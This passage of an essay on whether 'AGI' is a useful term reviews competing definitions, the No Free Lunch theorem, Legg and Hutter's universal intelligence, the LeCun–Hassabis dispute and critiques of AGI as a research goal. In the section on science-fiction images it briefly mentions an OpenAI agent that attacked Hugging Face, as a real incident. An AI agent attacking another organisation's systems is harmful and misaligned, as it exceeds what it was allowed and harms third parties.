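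The answer also depends on how often a worker is allowed to fail. According to Huxiu, Astra can work on its own for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Google DeepMind's "Competent" level compares a system with the median skilled adult on most tasks, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate from such a person.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, prefers a harder test. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten difficult tasks. They would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reposts his comments.

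The consulting firm Forrester disagrees. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts and describes several of Marcus's ten requirements as closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra, September 2026 | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Mixed results on computer and office tasks | Not shown |
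| ARC Prize | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup | ARC Prize does not claim so |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level | Works alone for 12 hours at 50% reliability, 70 minutes at 80% | Depends on the reliability required |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No known success by any AI | No |
| Forrester | The firm's own assessment | Yes, barely |
| Brockman's personal view | Computer use and ARC-AGI-3 | Yes |

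*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found a similar split using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It checked whether several families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on learning efficiency or a full range of mental abilities did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence of AI replacing workers. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

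There is some evidence against Toner. In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* went through four of the most prominent definitions and found that AI met none of them. They were Google DeepMind's, OpenAI's, the one in *A Definition of AGI*, and that of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who requires AI to match people at almost every cognitive task. If the leading definitions agree that AI is not yet AGI, people who announce AGI may be using the word loosely. Todd worries that such announcements make AGI sound unimportant, because people see that little has changed.

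Astra has since narrowed some of the gaps he listed, such as trouble with simple web navigation and with projects that last more than a couple of days, but nothing in the table is a clear yes for any of his four definitions. So people disagree about whether current AI is AGI, but the best-known definitions differ less on this than Toner's three imaginary speakers do. Todd still thinks it would be ideal to stop saying "AGI" and use more precise terms.

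### The long drive

Getting close to AGI may be like reaching the end of a long drive. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London knows where they are going, even if the passengers later argue about whether they arrived at the ring road, in the first suburb or at Trafalgar Square. Ambiguity about the point of arrival does not show that the destination was incoherent. On this view, the arguments about Astra are to be expected as AGI gets close.

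This is a good reply to people who say that "AGI" never meant anything, but Toner doesn't say that. She thinks the term "had a good run" but is too vague to use now that AI is closer to what it describes.

The comparison also assumes that the possible stopping points lie along one road, so a driver who keeps going will soon pass them all. This may not be true of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers Google DeepMind's levels, Chollet's learning efficiency and the human-ability tests in *A Definition of AGI*, and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one. If so, continuing in the same direction won't necessarily meet every definition.

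The definitions might still be met within a few years of each other. Forrester thinks AGI arrived in 2026. *A Definition of AGI* sets a stricter standard, and one of its co-authors sees an even chance that a public model will come close to meeting it by the end of 2028. A gap of two or three years would have been a trivial error in a forecast from 1997, but it is harder to ignore for a government that has to decide in 2026 what to do about AGI.

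### A more exact definition

Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told Science News that "we don't know what we want", and that this leaves researchers with no roadmap and no reliable way to recognise AGI. People could make the term more precise instead of abandoning it. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. The co-authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists.

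"A Definition of AGI" defines the term as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It breaks this down into ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of data on how people perform on different mental tests. The paper gives each ability a weight of 10% and divides most of them into narrower abilities with sample tasks. In one task, the system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on its choices. In another, it has to recall the name of someone it met the day before. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

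| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

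The definition partly avoids the flaw that Narayanan and Kapoor found in benchmarks. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword them to catch systems that were trained on the answers. However, two graders can arrive at different scores.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains how a testable definition makes forecasts easier to compare and check. Around that time, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away, while leaders at Anthropic were predicting extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027. Nobody could tell how much they disagreed, because they might have been predicting different things. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, used it to make a forecast that others can check. He gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95%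 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He thinks ordinary engineering will fix most of the weaknesses in the table, and that only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

The main technical criticism concerns the total. GPT-5 gets more than half marks despite scoring nothing for long-term memory storage, because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and replaces the average with a family of averages:

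((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and p controls how far a strong score can compensate for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores matter more. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which gives weak scores even more weight. Fourati averages the results over all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, Fourati's starting total, to 24%.

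The exact size of the drop shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on the number used in place of a zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's memory score with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. The criticism also has more effect on how far away AGI looks than on what counts as AGI, since a system with full marks for every ability scores 100% with any of these averages. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept the basic point. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Khoja's threshold of 95% is safer than it may look, because a system must get more than half marks for every ability to exceed it.

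*a bad definition of agi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the conditions of the test. Hendrycks and his co-authors switch off external tools when they test long-term memory, because they regard some tools as workarounds that hide a weakness, as internet search can hide unreliable recall. But they let GPT-5 reason step by step in writing, which the essay considers just as much of a workaround for weak logic. The essay concludes that a real AGI could fail the test because it was built differently from a human mind. The same question applies to Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which differ by 37 points depending on whether the memory features count as part of the system. Even with a detailed definition, which makes this kind of disagreement easier to locate, someone has to decide what to switch off.

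Graded schemes such as Google DeepMind's levels avoid a single yes-or-no answer, but people still have to agree on which tasks to include, which humans to compare against and how reliable a system must be at each level.

A precise definition also helps only if people use it. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Huang announced the following month that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded by citing the ten tasks from his own bet, although he had co-written the definition less than a year before. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* predicts that such disagreements will continue no matter how much new evidence appears. Calling something intelligent is partly a judgement of its worth, and people who value different abilities will keep choosing different tests.

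## The argument that no intelligence is general

Several researchers deny that "general intelligence" refers to anything. They argue that people are good at a limited set of tasks and mistake that set for all possible tasks. On this view, "general" describes neither human intelligence nor any machine that anyone could build, so a more exact definition of AGI would not make the term useful.

### Togelius's failed definitions

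Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the book *Artificial General Intelligence*. One of its central arguments is that nobody can define AGI. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), he considers a series of definitions and rejects them all.

He first considers an AI that can do everything. If "everything" means solving every possible problem in a fixed time, he says, a mathematical result called the No Free Lunch theorem rules it out. Also, nobody knows what the set of all possible problems looks like.

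He then considers defining AGI as an AI that is good at roughly the kind of thinking people are good at. Human abilities, he says, are "a motley bunch" that cover a small part of what minds could do, and even a raven, a cuttlefish or a Commodore 64 (a home computer from 1982) is better than us at something. It is also unclear which human activities count as thinking, and whether they include falling in love or making a carbonara. People train for years to become good at things, so it is unclear how much training the AI should be allowed.

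Psychologists measure what they call general intelligence, or the g factor, but Togelius points out that they derive it statistically from tests they invented, and that different tests would give a different measure. The g factor is a real finding, but it compares people with one another, so it can't show that humans are good at a large share of all possible tasks.

Togelius finds an economic definition of AGI the most defensible. Under this definition, AGI would match an average professional in quality and cost on about 90% of economically important tasks that don't involve handling physical objects. He rejects this too, because technology keeps changing which tasks are important. For example, monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and spellchecking used to be a job. He says the definition, taken literally, implies that "we have reached AGI several times".

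Fixing the list of tasks at a particular date would answer both this complaint and Altman's, but Togelius objects that AGI would then mean something else the following year. Including all future tasks would be worse, because nobody could test a system without waiting decades to find out what those tasks were.

Tying the definition to a fixed date seems a better remedy than Togelius allows. Economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that they update from time to time, and nobody concludes that inflation cannot be defined. A definition based on the work people did in January 2025 would be a little arbitrary, but researchers could test AI systems against it. His stronger claim, that AGI cannot be defined at all, therefore depends heavily on the theorem.

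### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A search method looks for a good option by trying options one at a time, as when a firm looks for the cheapest delivery route. A problem assigns a score to every option. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert writes the result as:

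Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

Here f is a problem, and both sums run over every possible f. A and B are any two search methods, m is the number of different options each has tried, Φ measures how well each has done, and E is the expected value. If A beats B on some problems, B must beat A by the same total amount on the rest. This is true even if B picks options at random, or if A tries to find the lowest point in a landscape while B mistakenly climbs.

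Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem about learning from examples. To see why it holds, suppose an unknown rule gives each of three inputs the answer yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A predictor sees the first two answers and has to guess the third. One predictor always guesses that the third answer will match the second, and another always guesses the opposite.

| First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Guess "same as second" | Guess "opposite of second" |
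|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each predictor is right under four of the eight rules, as any other predictor would be, however clever. Whatever the first two answers are, exactly two rules fit them, and those rules give different third answers. Any guess is therefore right under one rule and wrong under the other.

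Chollet once drew the same conclusion as Togelius. Mind Matters (2018) quotes an essay in which he wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.

However, the average in the table counts all eight rules equally. Suppose instead that the two rules that give the same answer every time have a 35% chance each, and the other six have a 5% chance each. The first predictor is then right 80% of the time and the second 20%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer describes how well a predictor will do.

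The real world is much more like the second case. If nature's rules were a uniform random draw from all possible rules, past experience would be no guide to anything, and learning would be pointless for both people and machines. Wolpert warns that readers should "in no sense" take the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution. He and Macready wrote in 1997 that the problems people face in practice are certainly not distributed uniformly.

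In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. They think problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, the heights on a map vary fairly smoothly from one point to the next, and shuffling them produces noise that doesn't resemble a real landscape.

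Wolpert stresses that knowing the world is not uniform isn't enough to determine which method to use. A method succeeds because it suits the problems it is applied to, so the theorem still implies that any successful learner has built-in assumptions about the world. Togelius is therefore right that nothing could be general across every logically possible world, but this doesn't rule out a system that is general across the problems that arise in ours.

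### Weighting worlds by simplicity

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later tried to define generality mathematically with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. Reward represents achieving a goal, so the framework can cover both winning a game and solving a puzzle.

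To turn this into a number, they had to combine an agent's results across infinitely many environments. They couldn't weight infinitely many environments equally, so they gave more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has about one in a million.

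Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions tended to bring rewards would score higher, because it could exploit some regularity in most environments. The measure therefore captures the difference between narrow and general AI that the term "AGI" was coined to express. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is set up to process information from the human senses.

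Nobody can compute the score, because nobody can compute K in general. Finding a short program for an environment shows that K is at most that program's length. Proving that no shorter program would work requires checking all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they offer a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the measure and called building a practical test from it "not straightforward".

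The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor. Wolpert considers a preference for short programs another assumption about which problems are likely.

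Complexity also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes an environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But even a 20-bit change would multiply or divide the environment's weight by about a million, so the choice of language could affect which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

### LeCun and Hassabis

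Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta for AMI Labs, objects to calling even human intelligence general. On a podcast in December 2025 he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. He also cited Moravec's observation that tasks easy for people and animals can be hard for machines, noting that robots still can't do what any cat can. The Decoder reported these remarks in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

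Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains come close to this, and so do AI foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

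The two men disagreed less about the AI of the time than about the word. At Davos the following month, according to Fortune (2026), both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis added that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI. His reply to LeCun is therefore puzzling, because if foundation models are already general in the sense he described on X, he must mean something else by the G in AGI.

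Hassabis's standard for generality is also very easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a Commodore 64 could run any program, including any learning program, so the standard doesn't explain why a person seems more general than a home computer.

LeCun's standard has the opposite problem, because nothing finite can meet it. In a 2026 paper, he and three co-authors replied to Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most possible problems are beyond any finite system. A picture made of 10 × 10 black or white dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, so there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort such pictures into two groups. Almost none of these follow a pattern, so to learn a typical one, a system would have to memorise about 10³⁰ separate answers, far more than any brain or computer can store.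 If failing at tasks like this makes people specialised, then every possible mind is specialised, and we need another word for how Deep Blue, which could only play chess, differs from Kasparov.

Some systems are more general than others in the ordinary sense of the word. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. LeCun's chess example is about how well people perform, but Deep Blue can beat Kasparov at chess and still be the narrower of the two.

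Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing intelligence on a single scale and expect AI's capabilities to be uneven in unfamiliar ways. Two systems with very different strengths might be impossible to rank clearly, even though Kasparov and Deep Blue can be ranked.

LeCun's argument is stronger as an objection to treating "human-level" and "general" as synonyms. A machine could have a wider range of abilities than a person but lack some that humans have, and it would not be AGI under Hassabis's Davos definition.

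LeCun himself values something close to what others call generality. He suggests in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that large language models aren't intelligent, because someone shows real intelligence by solving new problems without prior training.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), the paper in which LeCun answered Hassabis, also proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. It defines SAI as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The proposed measure is how quickly a system learns new skills. An SAI might therefore be unable to do most things when its developers first switch it on.

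They argue that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. They say a definition that covers every computable task is not feasible, because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They consider definitions limited to human abilities or valuable work inconsistent, because the word "general" is then applied to a subset of tasks. Definitions based on performance are, in their view, hard to assess because the list of tasks to check keeps growing. Their table of failures lists the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, as inconsistent and as impossible to assess.

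The complaint about consistency relies on a more literal meaning of "general" than most people use. By that meaning, general stores and general practitioners wouldn't be general either. The point about energy is more serious, but it assumes that learning one task doesn't help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, though it harms performance when they compete for the same capacity.

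The authors favour specialist systems because they expect them to outperform general ones. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, made large gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. They write that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". They accept that a single system might match the specialists if it specialised internally, for example by sending different tasks to different parts of itself, as some large models do.

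This exception makes the claim hard to refute, because a system that excelled at both protein folding and laundry folding would count as internally specialised, even though one machine did both. LeCun doesn't rule out broader systems either. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he says the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized" but mentions a hope that more generic ones will follow.

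SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike him, they don't call such an intelligence general, and they reject human performance as the standard for measuring progress. Rejecting that standard has some merit. A system that improves by playing against itself or exploring simulations can overtake people without imitating them, and tests built around human abilities miss useful tasks that no human can do. But SAI's own definition still uses a human standard, and it is a demanding one, because an AI that could learn to beat people at anything they do would be closer to superintelligence than to most versions of AGI.

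It is also unclear whether SAI meets the authors' own requirement that it be possible to assess. To exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, they require that tasks outside the human domain be useful, but they don't define usefulness. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument.

Measuring how quickly a system adapts overall requires choosing how much weight to give each task, as Legg and Hutter did when they favoured simple environments. A system that learns a new programming language in a minute but needs a year to learn to drive could be rated fast or slow, depending on the weights. The definition of SAI also doesn't specify how fast an AI must learn to qualify, so two people could agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it was SAI.

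## The argument that the term misdirects research

In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors published the position paper *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that AI researchers choose worse goals when they treat AGI as a "north star", a single distant aim for the whole field. They decline to define AGI themselves, because the disagreement about what it means is part of their case.

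### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or common ways of ending up with a poor research goal. They say that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, but they don't claim that AGI created any of them.

The paper calls the first the "illusion of consensus". People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, so they never discuss what the goal should be. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Someone who joined the effort because of the charter might not have agreed to work toward that. The paper calls for open disagreement about AGI, like that in research on fairness in machine learning, where researchers widely accept that fairness has several mathematical definitions, some of which are incompatible,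 and that choosing between them involves values.

The charge of "supercharging bad science" is that vague concepts lead to weak experiments. If nobody has said what would count as failure, researchers can't design a test that the idea might fail, and they can interpret almost any result as a success. The paper's example is a 2022 study by Fei and colleagues, which treated a model's ability to link particular objects with a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination". The researchers could measure the linking, but calling it "imagination" makes it easy to skip the question of whether it has much to do with what people do when they imagine things.

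Two other confusions make this worse. A high benchmark score is an engineering result, showing that a tool works on the benchmark, but papers often present it as confirming a scientific hypothesis. Researchers also blur exploratory work, which looks for ideas, with confirmatory work, which tests an idea stated in advance. It is hard to say what a result confirms when the idea is that a system is a step towards AGI.

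"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts in code that take more work to fix later. Developers take on generality debt when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including doing many tasks from a fixed list, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

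The paper's example is the "holistic" benchmark, which is supposed to measure overall ability. According to research it cites, such benchmarks tend to be collections of unrelated tests. Each may measure its own task properly, but the tasks don't always match what users need. If a hospital wants software to summarise patients' notes, an overall score doesn't show how often the software leaves out an allergy. The hospital has to do that testing itself because the developers postponed it.

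The other three traps need less explanation:

- **Presuming value-neutrality** means treating a choice of goal as purely technical when it depends on values. One of the paper's examples is "universal intelligence", Legg and Hutter's formula. It looks like pure mathematics, but its authors had to decide which environments matter most.
- In a **goal lottery**, luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. Deep learning took off in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it happened to be available. Researchers also chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige.
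- **Normalized exclusion** means that people affected by AI, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals. Few universities can afford the computing power that large companies use, so the companies have an advantage in setting the agenda.

### Why not define AGI better?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals very specifically and that the field pursue many goals by many methods, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly among them. They also recommend that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals.

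They then consider keeping AGI as the goal and improving its definition instead. They cite Google DeepMind's levels of AGI as a thoughtful example and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps, but they give three reasons for preferring their own view.

Critics of the term say people often want AGI as a goal because they want one large vision to unify the field, and that such a vision conflicts with having many specific goals. This argument is only partly convincing. *A Definition of AGI*, which appeared a few months after the conference, sets out a goal more specific than most research goals, and that goal would conflict with having many others only if everyone had to pursue it.

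Critics of the term also argue that "intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for everything, so the word will attract hype however carefully researchers define it. Their argument gained support when Jensen Huang later declared, without giving a definition, that AGI had arrived.

Finally, they say that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI and at least as disputed. They reply that established methods can check whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic processes could settle some of the disagreements. That may work for judging a product, but it gives researchers little help in deciding what to work on next.

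### Testing a system that is meant to do anything

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, published a harsher critique in 2024. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue in part that an undefined system such as AGI can't be properly tested for safety, unlike a system with a specific application.

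Engineers normally test a product against a specification, which states what the product must do and under what conditions. A lift rated for eight people, for example, has to carry eight people safely. But if a company says its system can do anything, testers have no list of uses to check and no point at which testing is complete. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. They urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

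Jagged capabilities strengthen this argument, because good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another. But the argument is against general-purpose systems, whatever they are called. OpenAI's models would still have no complete specification if the company had never used the term "AGI".

There are also partial solutions. The hospital can write a specification for summarising notes and test a general model against it. Developers can test for particular dangers and block some uses. These steps don't show that a model is safe for every purpose, and people will keep finding purposes that nobody tested. A narrow scope isn't sufficient either. When a system has to be extremely reliable, engineers want to understand its internal design as well as test it, and they can't yet properly understand the design of even narrow systems built by machine learning.

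### The ideological associations

The other part of the critique is about why people want AGI. Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres regards transhumanism, which aims to radically enhance human beings through technology, as the "backbone" of the group. Torres traces its ideas to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who hoped to improve humanity through selective breeding.

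In Truthdig's conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she was surprised by how direct the link to AGI was. She found it in Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI, and then in Goertzel's writing on cosmism, a movement that hopes to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. She concluded that he wanted AGI to create beings that would succeed humans. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* goes further, saying that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

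In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many arguments in Silicon Valley depend on shared assumptions that outsiders may miss, and that the acronym can help explain them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. It isn't unusual, for example, for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Jaiswal notes, however, that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI shares the ideologies, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it.

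*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who described the six traps, makes a similar criticism. It lists Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is.

The term's history is also mixed. Mark Gubrud used it before Goertzel did, in a warning about arms races. Even if the ideological history is right, it can't settle whether AGI is a good goal now, because people can have good reasons for pursuing something that others first wanted for bad ones. The argument about testing doesn't depend on the history.

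### Science-fiction images

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" and said he preferred "powerful AI". TIME reported the same preference after he spoke at a dinner in Davos in January 2025.

This would matter only if the word brought science fiction to mind and the association changed what people think. There is little evidence for either. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard about the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. Participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and programmes, though the script they heard had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted them. Still, a real incident can evidently bring the same images to mind, so dropping the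 word may not remove them.

No published experiment seems to have tested the label "AGI" itself. The closest is *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), in which 397 people were each given one of ten terms for a decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no further description. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot". But which term people saw made no significant difference when they judged whether humans or machines would be better at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suspect that the comparison with humans hid an effect, because people may have treated every term as "not a human".

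In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a system made a decision in a workplace. Langer and colleagues changed only what the story called the system, and found that the name could affect judgements such as how much people trusted it.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In a US survey by GovAI, a research organisation, it made no difference whether a question about the need for careful management referred to "AI", "robots" or both. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed some people pictures of menacing AIs from films. The pictures alone didn't change support for AI, but they did alter the effect of the accompanying text.

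One survey suggests that the public may understand "AGI" as something modest. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that US adults in 2023 gave median estimates of two years until AGI but five until "human-level AI" and superintelligence, excluding people who answered "never". The survey did not define the terms, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing, but respondents apparently expected AI to become general first and reach the human level later. This is better evidence for the illusion of consensus than for Amodei's complaint, since respondents would probably have expected AGI later if the term had mainly made them think of *Terminator*.

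An inexpensive experiment could settle more of this. Researchers could describe the same system to all participants, randomly vary whether they call it "AGI", "powerful AI" or "human-level AI", and compare how likely, dangerous or exciting each group finds it.

### Did the goal hold research back?

The companies that made AGI their aim have made strong technical progress since the six traps were published. An internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026. Having a vague goal does not seem to have stopped these companies from building more capable systems.

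Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that they were asking whether the goals were worthwhile and whether researchers could back up their claims, and that building capable models doesn't settle either question. Nor can anyone observe what the field would have produced if it had divided its computing power among many approaches. AlphaFold shows how much a specialised project can achieve, but it came from DeepMind, whose founders wanted AGI, so pursuing AGI did not prevent specialised work there.

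The companies' success is also partly due to the approach in the paper's first recommendation. Because nobody can train a model to be "more AGI", developers worked towards narrower targets they could measure, such as writing code, using a computer or solving new puzzles. A vague long-term goal seems to do less damage when the short-term goals are specific.

ARC-AGI-3 complicates the arguments of both sides. The paper was sceptical of Chollet's tests, which it expected to become one more benchmark for companies to chase. ARC-AGI-3 did record a large improvement in how models handle unfamiliar games, but Huang and Brockman then used high scores on it to support announcements of AGI that ARC Prize did not endorse. Those announcements went beyond the real engineering progress, which is roughly what the paper had warned about.

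By the paper's case for pluralism, pluralists should object to AGI taking most of the field's resources, but not to some researchers pursuing it. One of the paper's examples of a goal lottery is the decades when most of the field neglected deep learning, while industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. AGI was also an unpopular goal in the early 2000s, so a pluralist should have wanted somebody to work on it then.

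### What would change without the word

Only the illusion of consensus is mainly a problem with the word. The others have more to do with how researchers work, who pays them and what kind of systems they build.

| Trap | Would dropping "AGI" help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Yes, if nothing equally vague replaces it | People would have to describe the system they mean |
| Supercharging bad science | A little | "Imagination" invites the same inflated claims |
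| Presuming value-neutrality | Hardly | Any measure of intelligence ranks some abilities above others |
| Goal lottery | Hardly | High benchmark scores would still bring money and prestige |
| Generality debt | No | Companies would still sell models with no fixed purpose |
| Normalized exclusion | No | Companies would still have most of the computing power |

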